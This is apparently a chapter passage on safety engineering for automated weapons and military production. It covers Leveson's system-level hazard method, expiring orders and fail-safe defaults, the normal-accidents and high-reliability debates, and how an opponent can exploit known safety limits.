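Several safeguards can each work as specified and still fail in combination. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that many modern accidents happen this way. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced brief signals, which was normal. The software registered the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines. The spacecraft crashed, although neither the legs nor the software had malfunctioned.

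Conventional safety analysis estimates how often each part fails and combines the figures, so it would not have found this problem. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. Whoever or whatever controls a process acts on a model of it, and accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. Her method of analysis has four steps:

1. List the commands that each part of the system can give.
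2. Work out when each command would be dangerous.
3. Work out how the system could come to give it then, even if every part worked.
4. Change the design to prevent this.

In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used the method to check whether its new defence system could launch an interceptor by accident. The published examples describe a fictional version:

- Operators could turn off every rule for retiring old radar tracks. The computer would then go on believing that it was tracking a missile, and a mistaken permission to fire would immediately prepare a launcher.
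- Just after a launcher switched from simulated to live missiles, it could still receive an order meant for a test.
- An order to prepare for firing and a later order to cancel it travelled through different channels. If the first was late, it could arrive last and take effect.

Joint authority over weapons and production would create many more interactions like these. Suppose the weapons software is allowed to attack less certain targets only when more than 500 missiles are in stock, which saves missiles in a shortage. The factory software sets output at 10% above the previous month's use, which prevents shortages. Each rule is sensible and would pass its own tests. Together they keep the stock above 500, so the attacks on less certain targets continue. If those attacks use up each month's output, both attacks and output double about every seven months.

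A designer who asked when it would be dangerous to attack less certain targets might see that the size of the stock should not affect the decision. The method still relies on people to imagine the dangerous circumstances, the weakness Thompson found in specifications. But they can start from a limited list of commands instead of an endless list of possible events.

Leveson also wants nuclear command systems to be as simple as possible and to contain no AI, because engineers cannot show in advance that AI is trustworthy. Models have become far more capable since 2019, but that does not show they can be trusted.

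### Orders that expire and defaults that stop

Time limits would fix two of the interceptor faults. If radar tracks expired after a few minutes without new data, and orders to prepare a launcher expired after a few seconds, the system could not prepare a launcher based on old information. The system would also have to prevent operators from turning these limits off.

Expiry also helps when nobody notices a mistake. In the moonrise example, the factories kept making missiles after the moon had set because no rule lowered the alert. If production orders lapsed after four weeks unless a person renewed them, a mistaken order for 50 missiles a week would produce at most 200.

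Some weapons already have time limits. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes electronic locks on nuclear weapons that need two different codes. The military usually changes the codes on a regular schedule, so an old code is no longer enough to arm a weapon. A 1996 UN protocol requires at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must leave no more than one in a thousand still working after 120 days.

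Production orders that expire unless renewed create work for staff. If each order lapsed after four weeks, a ministry with 2,000 of them would have to review 100 every working day. At five minutes each, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day, and staff would soon be tempted to renew every order without reading it.

A related safeguard is a default that stops action when information or communication fails. The weaklink works this way, because severe damage leaves the warhead unable to detonate. A drone that lost contact with its base could hold its fire and fly home instead of continuing to attack on outdated information. But a warship whose anti-missile guns switched off whenever a cable broke would be easy to sink, so designers have to choose the default separately for each function.

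### Whether more safeguards cause more accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways that nobody expects and one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Safety devices can add to the problem. In 1966, at the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit, one of the metal plates that designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

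Safeguards in financial markets interacted badly on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes how measures against a sell-off delayed the start of trading in New York for nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds. The funds' prices then fell so sharply that they set off 1,278 trading halts. The price of a fund that held Nasdaq shares also swung violently, so the New York delays can't have been the only cause.

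Sagan applied similar reasoning to guards at a secure site. Extra guards may share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or encourage managers to take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested these three possibilities in a computer simulation, which supported two of them.

Safeguards can prevent accidents, but a system can have too many of them. In a hypothetical example, a system has 16 accidents a year without safeguards. Each safeguard halves that number, but each pair of safeguards interacts in ways that cause another 0.2 accidents a year. With four safeguards, the total is 2.2 accidents a year. With five it rises to 2.5, and with six to 3.25.

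Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, gave a more hopeful account after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company. *Organizing for Reliability* describes complex organisations that did risky work under time pressure and changed their lines of authority in busy periods and emergencies. The best of them were "nearly error free". On a carrier, even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop flight operations.

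This is good evidence that skilled organisations can run dangerous systems for a long time, but it applies poorly to joint authority over weapons and production. A carrier's crew can practise by landing aircraft every day, but nobody can practise an automated war between nuclear powers. Safety on a carrier also depends heavily on the crew's skill, and automation would remove many of the people who have it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) likewise argues that these findings are of limited use in complex, high-risk systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) identifies problems in both normal accident theory and high reliability research, including a confusion of reliability with safety. A missile launcher that fires immediately on every order is reliable, but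 it isn't safe if some of the orders are mistakes.

### Which limits survive an opponent

An enemy can study a weapons system's safety rules and exploit them, a threat that stock exchanges and power stations rarely face. Suppose an air-defence system may launch no more than 50 interceptors an hour. An enemy who knows this can send 60 drones at once, and at least ten will get through. If the system halts after five doubtful identifications, the enemy can use decoys to trigger the halt and then attack. If drones fly home when they lose contact, the enemy can defeat them by jamming their radio link. If two sensors must agree before the system fires, the enemy can prevent it from firing by blinding one of them.

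Keeping the limits secret or changing them often would help a little. It would help more if a country limited only its strikes on enemy territory and left its missile defences uncapped. Those defences might still shoot down a friendly aircraft, as Patriot did, but such errors are far smaller than a catastrophe. The limits would also slow the country's attacks somewhat, which generals may be reluctant to accept.

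Nuclear forces are harder to limit. If every launch needs a new order from people, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. A country can reduce the problem by making its forces hard to destroy, so that they can still retaliate if the order arrives late. A submarine crew can wait for days, while missiles in known silos may not survive the first hour. A lock that needs a human signal is also hard to defeat, because an enemy who knows how it works still doesn't know the signal's pattern.

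Limits on production reduce military effectiveness much less than limits on weapons do. If a batch of missiles takes 100 days to make, a day of review adds only 1% to the production time, whereas the same delay would make an air defence useless. An enemy could exploit a production cap by starting a war that needed far more missiles, but people could lift the cap within hours, long before the factories could increase output much.

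These easier limits do not reduce the danger from existing nuclear weapons. To reduce it, a government has to accept a greater chance that its weapons will not fire when it wants them to.
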